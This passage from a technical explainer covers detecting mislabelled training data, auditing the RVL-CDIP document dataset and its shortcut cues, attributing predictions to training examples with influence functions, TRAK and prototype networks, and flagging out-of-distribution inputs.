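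To decide how low a score must be to count as suspicious, the method plants some wrong labels. For the cat and dog classifier, one could take 200 photographs at random, label them as a made-up third class, and add a third output to the network. Because all 200 labels are wrong, their scores show how wrong labels score. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of these scores, so about 198 of the 200 fall at or below it. The method then flags any remaining example that scores below the cut-off.

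The method will therefore probably catch errors that resemble the planted ones. It may miss a cat labelled "dog" that looks like a dog, since the network can fit that label more easily than a meaningless one. The cut-off also doesn't limit false alarms, and a correctly labelled puli could easily fall below it.

### Comparing the detectors

Pickler and colleagues noticed that most detectors which use an ordinary training run differ in only three choices:

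- **Whose predictions to use.** They can come from a network that trained on the example or, as in confident learning, from one that did not.
- **How to measure disagreement with the label.** Options include the loss, the logit margin, and simply whether the predicted class differs from the label.
- **How to combine the epochs.** One can use only the last epoch, average the disagreement over all epochs, or average the probabilities first and then measure the disagreement.

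They tested combinations of these choices on image and tabular datasets in 17 settings. Each detector could flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, so if 20% of the labels were wrong, it could flag 20% of the examples. The researchers assumed that a person would correct every wrong label among the flagged examples, and they measured the share of wrong labels that remained. In the 20% case, a perfect detector would leave none of the wrong labels, and flagging at random would leave 80% of them.

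The table gives that share as a percentage for five of the image settings. In the first two, the researchers changed 20% of each class's labels to one other class. The label errors in the last three were made by people or came with data collected from the web.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 20% moved | CIFAR-100, 20% moved | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, 38% wrong | Food-101N, 19% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
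| Logit margin on epoch-averaged probabilities | 6.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Area under the margin | 8.3 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Average probability of the recorded label | 8.1 | 41.4 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Loss in the last epoch | 13.3 | 49.3 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Confident learning, pruned by class | 33.1 | 63.1 | 16.5 | 38.4 | 44.7 |
| Confident learning, pruned by noise rate | 23.8 | 37.7 | 20.5 | 38.3 | 60.1 |
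| Random choice | 80 | 80 | 60 | 62 | 81 |

The logit margin on epoch-averaged probabilities was the most dependable, although other detectors did better in some settings. After each class's probability is averaged over the epochs, the margin is the highest log probability among the other classes minus the log probability of the recorded label. For example, two photographs might each have an average probability of 0.3 for their recorded label, while the other two classes have 0.65 and 0.05 for the first photograph and 0.35 each for the second. The recorded label's probability alone makes the two equally suspicious, but the margin is 0.77 for the first and 0.15 for the second, because the network gives most of the probability to a single other class for the first. The margin helps most when annotators tend to confuse particular pairs of classes, as they often do.

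Confident learning normally sets the number of examples to flag, so the fixed budget could have put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the number that each version of confident learning set, and area under the margin still left fewer errors. They also found that held-out predictions, which come from networks that had not trained on the example, were usually no better than predictions from ordinary training, and often worse. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed, area under the margin left 8.3% of the errors with ordinary training and 18.7% with held-out predictions. This may be because each network trains on less data when some examples are held out.

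The margin was not always close to the best method. On a small set of heart-rate recordings, it left 31% of the errors, while a method that clusters the training records left 21%. A real auditor would also have to estimate the number of errors before setting such a budget.

A detector of wrong labels can flag too many examples from small classes. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) give a toy example in which 10% of the points belong to one class and 90% to the other, with five wrong labels in each. The ten points their detector ranked as most likely to be wrongly labelled were all from the small class. After they calibrated the network, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, the detector flagged points from both classes. Calibration also improved detection on a benchmark of 19 text and tabular datasets. It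 takes little computation but requires some held-out labelled data.

### Auditing a finished model

All these methods need the record of a training run or new training runs. Someone who takes over a finished classifier and its training data may have neither, and by then the network has often memorised the wrong labels, so wrongly labelled examples have as low a loss as correctly labelled ones. Li, Fan and colleagues designed the label-swap audit for this situation in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026).

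The audit uses each example's gradient. Memorising a label shrinks the changes the gradient would make to the network's weights, but it doesn't affect which weights would change most. The researchers therefore divide the absolute size of each change by the total. They call the result the example's allocation and average it over all examples with the same label. A cat labelled "dog" has an allocation unlike that of the average dog. The audit finds the other class whose average is closest, recomputes the allocation with that class as the label, and flags the example if it fits better than it did with the original label.

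The researchers compared the audit with confident learning in 11 settings with wrong labels, using the image network ViT-S. The table gives the averages. Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong.

| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for separating wrong labels from right ones | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Extra training runs | 4 | 0 |
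| Number flagged, as a share of the true number of errors | 93% | 74% |
| Test accuracy after retraining without the flagged examples | 90.3% | 90.2% |

The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in AUROC was not. The label-swap audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, and confident learning took about 23 minutes for all 50,000 training images. At its measured speed, the label-swap audit would take a little over two minutes for the full training set.

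The label-swap audit has higher precision but misses more errors. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and labels from human annotators, it found 45% of the wrong labels, while confident learning found about 70%. It found only 28% of the errors in which annotators had chosen a similar class, such as the wrong kind of tree, compared with 54% of the others. The audit therefore suits someone who wants to remove examples without checking each one, but it will underestimate the number of errors.

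The audit is also less useful when an early copy of the network is available. On the noisiest labels of CIFAR-10N, the ordinary loss after two epochs of training had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.965 for the audit of the finished network. Li and colleagues recommend their method for cases where only the final model is available.

### When the errors are systematic

Larson and Leach reviewed the RVL-CDIP test set and found an error or an unclear label on 11.8% of the pages. When they ran confident learning on the same set, it estimated an error rate of between 2.0% and 6.0% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

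The method compares each label with the predictions of a network trained on those same labels. This works if the errors are scattered. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 dogs and 1,500 cats, and 300 of the cats are labelled "dog". If those 300 are a random selection, there are four similar cats with the right label for every mislabelled one, so the network will usually predict "cat" for the mislabelled cats.

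Now suppose that 500 of the cats are hairless and that all 300 errors are among them, because some annotators mistook hairless cats for dogs. The network learns to give hairless cats a 0.6 probability of being dogs. Suppose it gives ordinary cats and dogs a 0.95 probability of being in the right class. The threshold for cat is then (1,000 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.4) / 1,200, or 0.86, and the threshold for dog is 0.87. A hairless cat labelled "dog" has a cat probability of only 0.4, so it does not count as a suspected cat. Confident learning finds none of the 300 errors and estimates an error rate of zero, when the true rate is 12%. Using held-out predictions doesn't help, since the annotators made the same mistake in every part of the dataset.

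The errors in RVL-CDIP are of this kind. Of the 3,878 pages that the reviewers moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, and of those they moved out of "invoice", 87% were budgets. The original labels probably came from library staff, and nobody had written down the boundaries between categories.

Other detectors that learn from the same labels share this weakness. Pickler and colleagues report that one class of Clothing1M had 149 right labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of their detectors did no better than chance on it. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes to a single similar class, the label-swap audit had an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.919 for confident learning. But 60% of the images in each affected class still had the right label, so this result doesn't cover cases where most examples of some kind are mislabeled.

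An auditor can check for this problem early by reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen examples by hand. If most of the errors are examples of one class labeled as one particular other class, ranking suspect labels is not enough, and the boundary between the two classes needs a written rule and a full review.

### Reviewing by hand and estimating the error rate

Because they could not rely on a detector, Larson and Leach had seven student volunteers review all 400,000 pages over about two years. The volunteers worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category. They consulted that category's criteria and marked whether each page belonged with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead checked every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. On a test sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

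The 10.5% of labels that they counted as errors are of three kinds:

- 5.2% of all pages fit none of the 16 categories.
- 3.8% belong to a different category from the one recorded.
- 1.5% fit the recorded category and at least one other.

The last kind are ambiguous rather than mislabelled, so by a strict definition the error rate is about 9%. It varied from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters, which makes it hard to compare a classifier's accuracy across categories.

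Few projects can afford such a review, but a small one can still give a fair estimate if it covers both flagged and unflagged examples. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 photographs and reviewers find that 400 of them have wrong labels. They then check 500 of the other 9,500 at random and find 10 errors, or 2%. That suggests about 190 errors among the unflagged photographs, for a total of 590, or 5.9%. With a random sample of n examples and an error rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about

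1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here it is 1.2 percentage points for the unflagged photographs, so the overall error rate is probably between 4.7% and 7.1%.

Even a large random sample can underestimate the share of wrong labels. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues checked 16,000 training pages of RVL-CDIP and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels, not counting pages with several valid labels. The full review found 9.0%, a difference larger than the margin of error of about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages and notice patterns they would miss in a sample. For example, reviewers had to see many pages before they noticed that press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation".

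### Looking for giveaway cues

Lawyers had stamped identification codes on the documents to track them during the litigation. In a sample of 11,200 pages, 92% had one. The codes don't describe a document's category, but documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because companies had filed similar papers together. About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with 5.

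To measure how much the codes reveal, Larson and Leach trained a classifier on only the codes' position, size, format and digits. It classified 69% of the test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. A second classifier, given only the file names, which contain the same numbers, did about as well.

The codes could therefore serve as a shortcut. To find out whether classifiers use them, the researchers trained a detector to locate the codes and covered them in white on every page. The accuracy of Donut, a public document classifier trained on RVL-CDIP, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Most other classifiers lost less, including seven that read only the page image (3.1 to 4.8 points) and two that read only the text (1.4 and 1.8 points). Most of the zero-shot models became slightly more accurate, so covering the codes had not made the pages harder to classify in general.

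Despite these losses, classifiers can learn to do almost as well without the codes. When the researchers trained the seven image classifiers on pages without codes, accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than with codes in both training and testing.

The classifiers used the codes mainly to reproduce questionable labels. Covering the codes lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 11.6 to 18.3 points on test pages that fit no single category or whose labels the reviewers could not settle, and by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages. A classifier cannot infer an arbitrary label from a page's content, but it often can from the page's place in the archive. After training on corrected labels, no classifier lost more than 1.5 points when the codes were covered, so correcting the labels had removed most of the benefit of using them.

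Anything the collection process adds to the data, including watermarks, borders and file names, is worth testing this way. Choices made after collection can matter as much. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so anyone who trains a text classifier on it has to choose a program to read the text. Switching programs changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive versions of a leading classifier differed by less than one point.

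### Retraining and comparing

The last step is to measure how much the defects affected accuracy. Larson and Leach tested classifiers on the original data, then with corrected test labels, then after retraining on corrected labels, and finally with the duplicates and codes removed as well. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of these classifiers. The linear classifier uses word counts and image features, and LayoutLMv3 is a network that reads both the text and the image.

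| Classifier | Original data | Corrected test labels | Retrained on corrected labels | Duplicates and codes also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image) | 90.9 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 93.4 |
| Linear classifier (both) | 93.1 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| LayoutLMv3 (both) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Donut (image) | 95.2 | 94.9 | Not retrained | 86.0 |

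Only the two best classifiers on the original data became less accurate when the test labels were corrected. For pages whose labels had changed, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the corrected label 16% of the time. As a result, the much simpler linear classifier overtook it, a small example of the reordering that Northcutt and colleagues had described. After retraining, LayoutLMv3 was ahead again.

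The reviewers assigned a new category to 1,166 test pages and dropped another 3,553 that fit no single category or remained unclear, so part of the improvement comes from an easier test. Comparing the second and third columns avoids this problem, because both use the same test pages. Retraining on corrected labels added 2.2 to 2.8 points for every retrained classifier.

The effects of the corrections are best measured together. Adding up their separate effects would have underestimated the final accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, partly because wrong labels were more common among test pages without a duplicate (13.1%) than among those with one (9.4%).

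A cleaner test set still consists of old tobacco documents, so Larson and Leach also used two collections from other sources. The first, RVL-CDIP-N, tests for covariate shift with 1,002 documents from twelve of the same categories. Most of the documents are recent, and many were never on paper. When tested on these documents instead of the original test set, the seven image classifiers trained on the original labels lost between 21.6 and 27.9 points of accuracy. For classifiers that used only text, or text and its position on the page, the drop was 2.4 to 5.7 points. The new documents are not especially difficult, since SigLIP, a zero-shot model, classified 92.3% of them correctly but only 56.2% of the original test pages.

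Correcting the training labels helped much more on these documents than on the original test set. The image classifiers gained 10.0 to 15.7 points, and LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from the 176 handwritten pages, fewer than a third of which it had classified correctly before. An auditor who used only the original test set would have greatly underestimated the effect of the label errors.

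The second collection, RVL-CDIP-O, tests for semantic shift. Its 2,915 documents, such as court filings and sheet music, belong to none of the categories, so a good classifier should assign them low confidence. Five image classifiers seemed to do this when the familiar documents came from the original test set, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93. When the familiar documents came from RVL-CDIP-N instead, the AUROCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.67. The classifiers' confidence had mostly separated old scans from modern documents. Even the best of the thirteen classifiers tested had an FPR@95 of 59.5% on the two new collections, so it would accept most of the documents it should refuse.

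## Explaining one prediction with training examples

When a classifier labels a photograph of a tabby on a lawn "dog", someone may want to know which training examples explain that prediction. This question is narrower than that of an audit, which looks for faults across a whole dataset. It can refer to the training photographs that the network treats as similar to the tabby, or to those without which it would have labeled the tabby "cat".

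The two lists can be very different. Suppose the most similar training photograph shows a spaniel on a lawn, and the training set contains a thousand more like it. Removing that one photograph and retraining would leave the prediction almost unchanged, because the others have the same effect on training. Removing a single photograph of a tabby wrongly labelled "dog" might change the prediction more, even if that photograph is less similar.

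### Nearest neighbours in feature space

The simplest way to find similar examples is to compute the features of the tabby and of every training photograph, then list the photographs whose features are closest to the tabby's. Poché and colleagues credit Caruana and colleagues with suggesting this for neural networks.

The list of neighbours depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose each photograph's features were only two numbers, and the tabby's were (3, 4). A photograph at (4, 3) is much closer by ordinary distance than one at (6, 8). Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it ranks (6, 8) first, as a perfect match. Both measures are common, so anyone who presents neighbours should say which one they used.

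Poché and colleagues describe two ways such a list can mislead. Where training data are sparse, even the nearest photograph may be far from the input, so it helps to report the distance too. The classifier may also give a neighbour a different label from the input's, which is confusing if the neighbour is supposed to justify the prediction.

### Neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searches for neighbours at every layer of a network instead of only the last. The method measures how well the labels of those neighbours support a prediction, using a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training.

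Suppose the network has three layers, and the method finds five neighbours of the tabby at each.

| Layer | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |

The nonconformity of a label is the number of neighbours that have a different label. For the tabby, it is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 for "dog" and 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 for "cat". To judge whether 4 is a lot, the method computes the nonconformity of each calibration photograph with its correct label. The p-value of a label is then

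p(label) = (calibration photographs with at least this much nonconformity) / (all calibration photographs)

If 30 of 200 calibration photographs have a nonconformity of 4 or more, and 2 have 11 or more, the p-values are 0.15 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat". The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, "dog", and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value, or 0.99 here.

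Confidence can be high even when the predicted label has little support. Suppose a photograph of a fox has eight dogs and seven cats among its neighbours, and the p-values are 0.05 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat". The confidence in "dog" is 0.96 because "cat" has little support, but the credibility is only 0.05 because "dog" has little support too. Credibility is a rank among familiar photographs, not the probability that the label is right, so rejecting everything with credibility below 0.05 should reject at most about 5% of familiar inputs.

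How ties are counted also matters, because nonconformity is a whole number. A spaniel whose 15 neighbours are all dogs has a nonconformity of 0 and therefore a credibility of 1. Papernot and Frosst describe the same method in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, but count only calibration examples with a larger nonconformity. If 120 of the 200 calibration examples also had a nonconformity of 0, the spaniel's credibility under their rule would be 0.4.

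In the 2018 experiments, Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 to 850 calibration images, and accuracy hardly changed. When they showed letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, average softmax confidence was 33% and average credibility was 6%. Comparing these averages somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because credibility is also lower than softmax confidence on many familiar images. An attacker who knows the method can alter an image so that its first-layer output resembles that of another class. This changed the prediction for 19.6% of MNIST digits and 70.0% of SVHN house numbers, though many of the altered images also looked ambiguous to people.

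Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a mistake reported by Stock and Cisse, in which an ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training photographs labelled "basketball" showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest photographs with that label showed white tennis players dressed in white on grass.

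Papernot and McDaniel had searched only within the predicted class, so basketball players were bound to appear. The informative part is what the players shared with the test image besides the sport. These similarities only suggested that the ball mattered, and the evidence that it did came from the crop. They note that the result does not rule out that skin colour also contributed.

### Marking what an input shares with its prototype

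A list of neighbours leaves the reader to guess what makes them similar. For tables of data, *Alike Parts* reduces the guesswork by marking the columns that mattered most to the model for both the input and its nearest prototype:

1. Compute how much each column contributed to the model's output, once for the input and once for the prototype.
2. Square the contributions and divide each by their total, so that they sum to 1 for each of the two.
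3. Multiply the two results for each column.
4. Mark the columns whose product is above the average.

The paper's example compares an apple with its prototype on seven columns. Ripeness contributed 3.65 for the apple and 3.16 for the prototype. These steps give products of 0.23 for ripeness, 0.05 for sweetness and 0.01 for size. The average product is 0.04, so the method should mark ripeness and sweetness, which are above it. The paper's table also marks size, but the paper's formula does not reproduce the table's weights.

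Squaring removes the sign, so a column can receive a mark even if it pushed the two predictions in opposite directions. The method also compares contributions, not values, so a mark on ripeness does not mean the two apples were equally ripe.

### Deriving the influence function

One way to find which training examples changed a prediction is to retrain the model without them, as Feldman and Zhang did by training on subsamples of the data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics, to estimate the effect without retraining.

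1. Training picks the weights θ that minimize the average loss R(θ) over n examples. At the minimum, the gradient of R is zero.
2. Give one training example z a little extra weight ε. Training now minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z, and the best weights move by some amount Δ.
3. At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. For a small move, the gradient of R changes from zero to about HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of R changes as the weights move. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).
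4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. The loss on a test example changes by its own gradient times that move:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z helped.

A model with a single weight θ shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the loss on each data point is half its squared distance from θ, and the data are 0, 1, 2 and 10. The best θ is the mean, 3.25, and H is 1. The gradient for the point 10 is 3.25 − 10 = −6.75, so the formula predicts that removing this point changes θ by −6.75/4, or about −1.69. The actual change is −2.25, since the mean of 0, 1 and 2 is 1. The formula underestimates the change by a quarter because it uses the curvature of all four points when only three remain. With 50,000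 points, it would underestimate the change by one part in 50,000.

The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one. Koh and Liang therefore approximated the loss with a convex function around the point where training stopped. For a network with ten million weights, the Hessian H has 100 trillion entries, so they approximated H⁻¹∇L(test) without computing H in full.

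### Why influential examples need not look similar

Koh and Liang show how influence differs from similarity in logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer. Their formula multiplies the similarity between the training and test inputs by the model's error on the training example. Suppose two training examples have identical features but opposite labels, and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 for one and therefore 0.01 for the other. The errors are 0.01 and 0.99, so the second example has 99 times as much influence, in the opposite direction. The formula also includes the Hessian, which gives an example more influence if few others constrain the weights in the same direction.

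"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared two classifiers of dogs and fish, each trained on 900 photographs per class. One was an Inception network with only its last layer retrained, and the other worked from raw pixels. Both correctly labelled the same photograph of a clownfish. For the pixel-based classifier, training images had less influence on the prediction the more they differed from that photograph. Similar fish mostly helped, while similar dogs mostly hurt. For the network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that were very different from the test fish, even in the network's own features, so a list of nearest neighbours would have left them out.

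Influence can also reveal a gap in the data. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

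### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, made influence estimates practical for larger networks. Their method works in five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. It then behaves like logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Shorten each gradient, which has as many entries as the network has weights, by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
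3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.
4. Average over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero, so that the small ones become exactly zero.

For a single network, the score of training example i for a test example is

φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) × (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of example i. The last factor again gives more influence to examples the network fits badly. The full formula for removing an example also has a denominator. In the model with four points, that denominator is 1 − 1/4, which turns −1.69 into the correct −2.25. Park and colleagues left it out because it made little difference in practice.

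Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed the errors at each step in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. The linear approximation and the shortening can both cause large errors, so ranking examples by TRAK score can give a considerably different order from ranking them by true influence. But examples with a much larger true influence still get much larger scores. TRAK is therefore better for shortlisting influential examples than for identifying the most influential one. The main theorems assume fewer weights than training examples, whereas image networks usually have more.

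### How well the estimates predict retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining a small network with 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. To retrain, they removed each digit and continued from the existing weights instead of starting from scratch, which probably made the changes easier to predict.

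Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, a test that has since become common. The tester trains networks on many random subsets of the training data and records each network's output on a test example. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores that the method being tested gives to the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. TRAK did about as well as an earlier method that trains thousands of networks, and used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Similarity between features did not meaningfully predict the outputs.

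Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predicted the effects of removing training data much more accurately. They fixed every random choice in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, then differentiated through the whole training run to compute how the final loss responds to each example's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this quantity a metagradient and notes that one metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods, including TRAK. On a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

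The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which predicts the average result over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom asked what would have happened in one particular run, and a method that averages over runs can't predict what is peculiar to that run. Their question is more relevant, though, to someone who wants to explain an answer from one finished classifier.

MAGIC has three main limitations. Its accuracy falls as the share of removed data grows towards 20%. The training procedure has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, so it may need to be modified. MAGIC also needs a separate computation for each test example, which takes three to five times as long as training the network. On CIFAR-10 that is about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so explaining 100 predictions would take 25 hours. TRAK takes much longer than MAGIC to explain one prediction, but it takes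 hardly any longer to explain 100 predictions than to explain one.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 every attribution method tested became more accurate when it scored fewer candidate training examples.

For text, similarity search sometimes does as well as influence methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting: BM25, a search method based on shared words, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, and simple similarity matched influence functions on text classification. A similarity search is therefore worth including as a baseline.

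All these tests remove examples at random, but a user cares about the few at the top of the list. Removing those few and retraining tests their effect directly. If all the random choices in training stay fixed, one retraining shows whether that run would have labelled the tabby "cat" without them. A different run might depend on different examples.

### Networks with built-in prototypes

The methods so far explain a network after it has been trained. Another approach builds the comparison with examples into the network. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Oscar Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a network that classifies an image by its distances to a set of learned prototypes. A second network turns these prototypes into pictures. *This Looks Like That* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images instead. Its prototypes are patches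 of training photographs, such as a dog's snout.

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, set out how ProtoPNet gets from patches to a class. The network first turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. It then finds the distance d from each patch to each prototype and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when d is 0. The model keeps only each prototype's highest similarity to any patch, and a final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these values. A prototype's weight is usually about 1 for its own class and below 0 for the others. The table shows an invented case with four prototypes and an ε of 0.0001.

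| Prototype | d² to the closest patch | Similarity | Weight for dog | Weight for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's snout | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dog's ear | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat's eye | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat's whiskers | 3 | 0.29 | −0.5 | 1 |

The score for dog is 2.40 + 1.10 − 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.29) = 3.01, and the score for cat is −0.77, so the network predicts "dog".

This design is attractive because the explanation is the computation itself. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, call an explanation intrinsic if it is part of the model's own computation and post hoc if a separate procedure produces it afterwards. In the table, the snout's contribution of 2.40 to the score for dog is exact, whereas TRAK's attributions are estimates.

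Showing only the best-matching prototypes may leave out part of the computation. Soria and colleagues calculate how many must be shown to guarantee the prediction. If a reader sees only the snout's similarity of 2.40, each of the other three similarities could be anywhere from 0 to 2.40, and the answer could still be "cat". Once the reader also sees the ear's 1.10, neither cat prototype can exceed 1.10. Together they reach at most 2.20, less than the dog prototypes' 3.50, so the answer must be "dog". With ten cat prototypes, the same two matches would not be enough to guarantee "dog". The number needed varies between images, whereas ProtoPNet's designers recommended showing a fixed number.

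### Similar to the network, or similar to people?

The guarantee concerns the network's arithmetic and does not establish that two patches close in feature space look alike to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that they need not. They made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. They also trained ProtoPNet on photographs whose compression differed between classes, and the similarities then depended on compression traces that people hardly see.

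Similar tiny changes also fool ordinary networks, so the first result is not specific to prototypes. It is more damaging for ProtoPNet, however, because its explanations rely on the claim that one patch looks like another. The compression result is arguably more worrying in practice, since it can occur without an attacker. If all the dogs in a collection were photographed with one camera, ProtoPNet could match two ears because of the shared camera rather than any likeness between the ears. A patch's feature vector can also depend on pixels outside the patch, so a match on the ear may partly reflect the lawn around it.

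One reply is to explain the similarity itself. Nauta and colleagues (2021) altered the hue, texture or shape in an image and measured how much its similarity to a prototype changed. If changing the hue removes the match, then the match depended on colour.

Newer designs change the network instead. PIP-Net, from 2023, trains on two altered versions of each photograph and rewards the network for matching corresponding patches to the same prototype. This should make similarity less sensitive to the alterations used in training, but it doesn't protect against cues that those alterations leave unchanged. ProtoPool takes a prototype's highest similarity to any part of the image and subtracts its average similarity across the whole image. A prototype that matches grass everywhere then scores close to 0, while one that matches a single snout loses little from the subtraction.

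Many other successors change how the network measures similarity. Several use cosine similarity, which Soria and colleagues cite as the main reason such networks now reach the best accuracy for their type. Others represent a prototype as a probability distribution instead of a point. Neither change alone brings the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's judgment.

Innani and colleagues distinguish two tests for an explanation. Changing the highlighted region should change the prediction, and an expert should find the explanation meaningful. A highlighted patch of lawn could pass the first test and fail the second, while a highlighted snout could look convincing but have no effect on the prediction. Few researchers run the first test. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers on prototype methods in medical imaging, chosen mostly for their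 new designs. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

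## Flagging inputs that lie outside the training distribution

Methods that explain a prediction with training examples return examples for every input, even an unfamiliar one. If a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs is given a photograph of a fox, the photograph still has nearest neighbours in the training set, although neither label is correct. It therefore makes sense to check first whether an input resembles the training data. The usual detectors work well for some kinds of unfamiliar input and hardly at all for others, and the inputs they miss can reveal what the classifier never learned.

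### From a score to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a score that should be higher for familiar inputs.
2. Compute it for ID examples that the classifier has not trained on, and set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them. With 1,000 examples, the threshold is the 51st-lowest score.
3. Collect near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and remove any images that show one of the trained classes.
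4. Report AUROC and FPR@95 for each set separately.
5. Look at the ID images that the detector flagged and the OOD images that it accepted.

The threshold for flagging an input has to come from held-out examples, because training examples score as more typical than new examples from the same distribution. Networks are usually more confident about examples they were trained on, and a training photograph's nearest neighbor in the training set is itself, at a distance of zero.

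Separate results for each test set matter because an easy set can make the problem look solved. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. Even with the best detector for each set, FPR@95 ranged from 1.2% for photographs of plants to 65.0% for their own set of near-OOD images.

The images in all the sets should also have the same resolution, because a detector could otherwise succeed just by separating blurry images from sharp ones. For this reason, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, shrank their small-image datasets to the lowest resolution among them before enlarging them again.

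FPR@95 also doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming photographs are OOD and the detector has an FPR@95 of 17%. It will flag 83 of the 100 OOD photographs and 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, so about six in seven flags will be false alarms.

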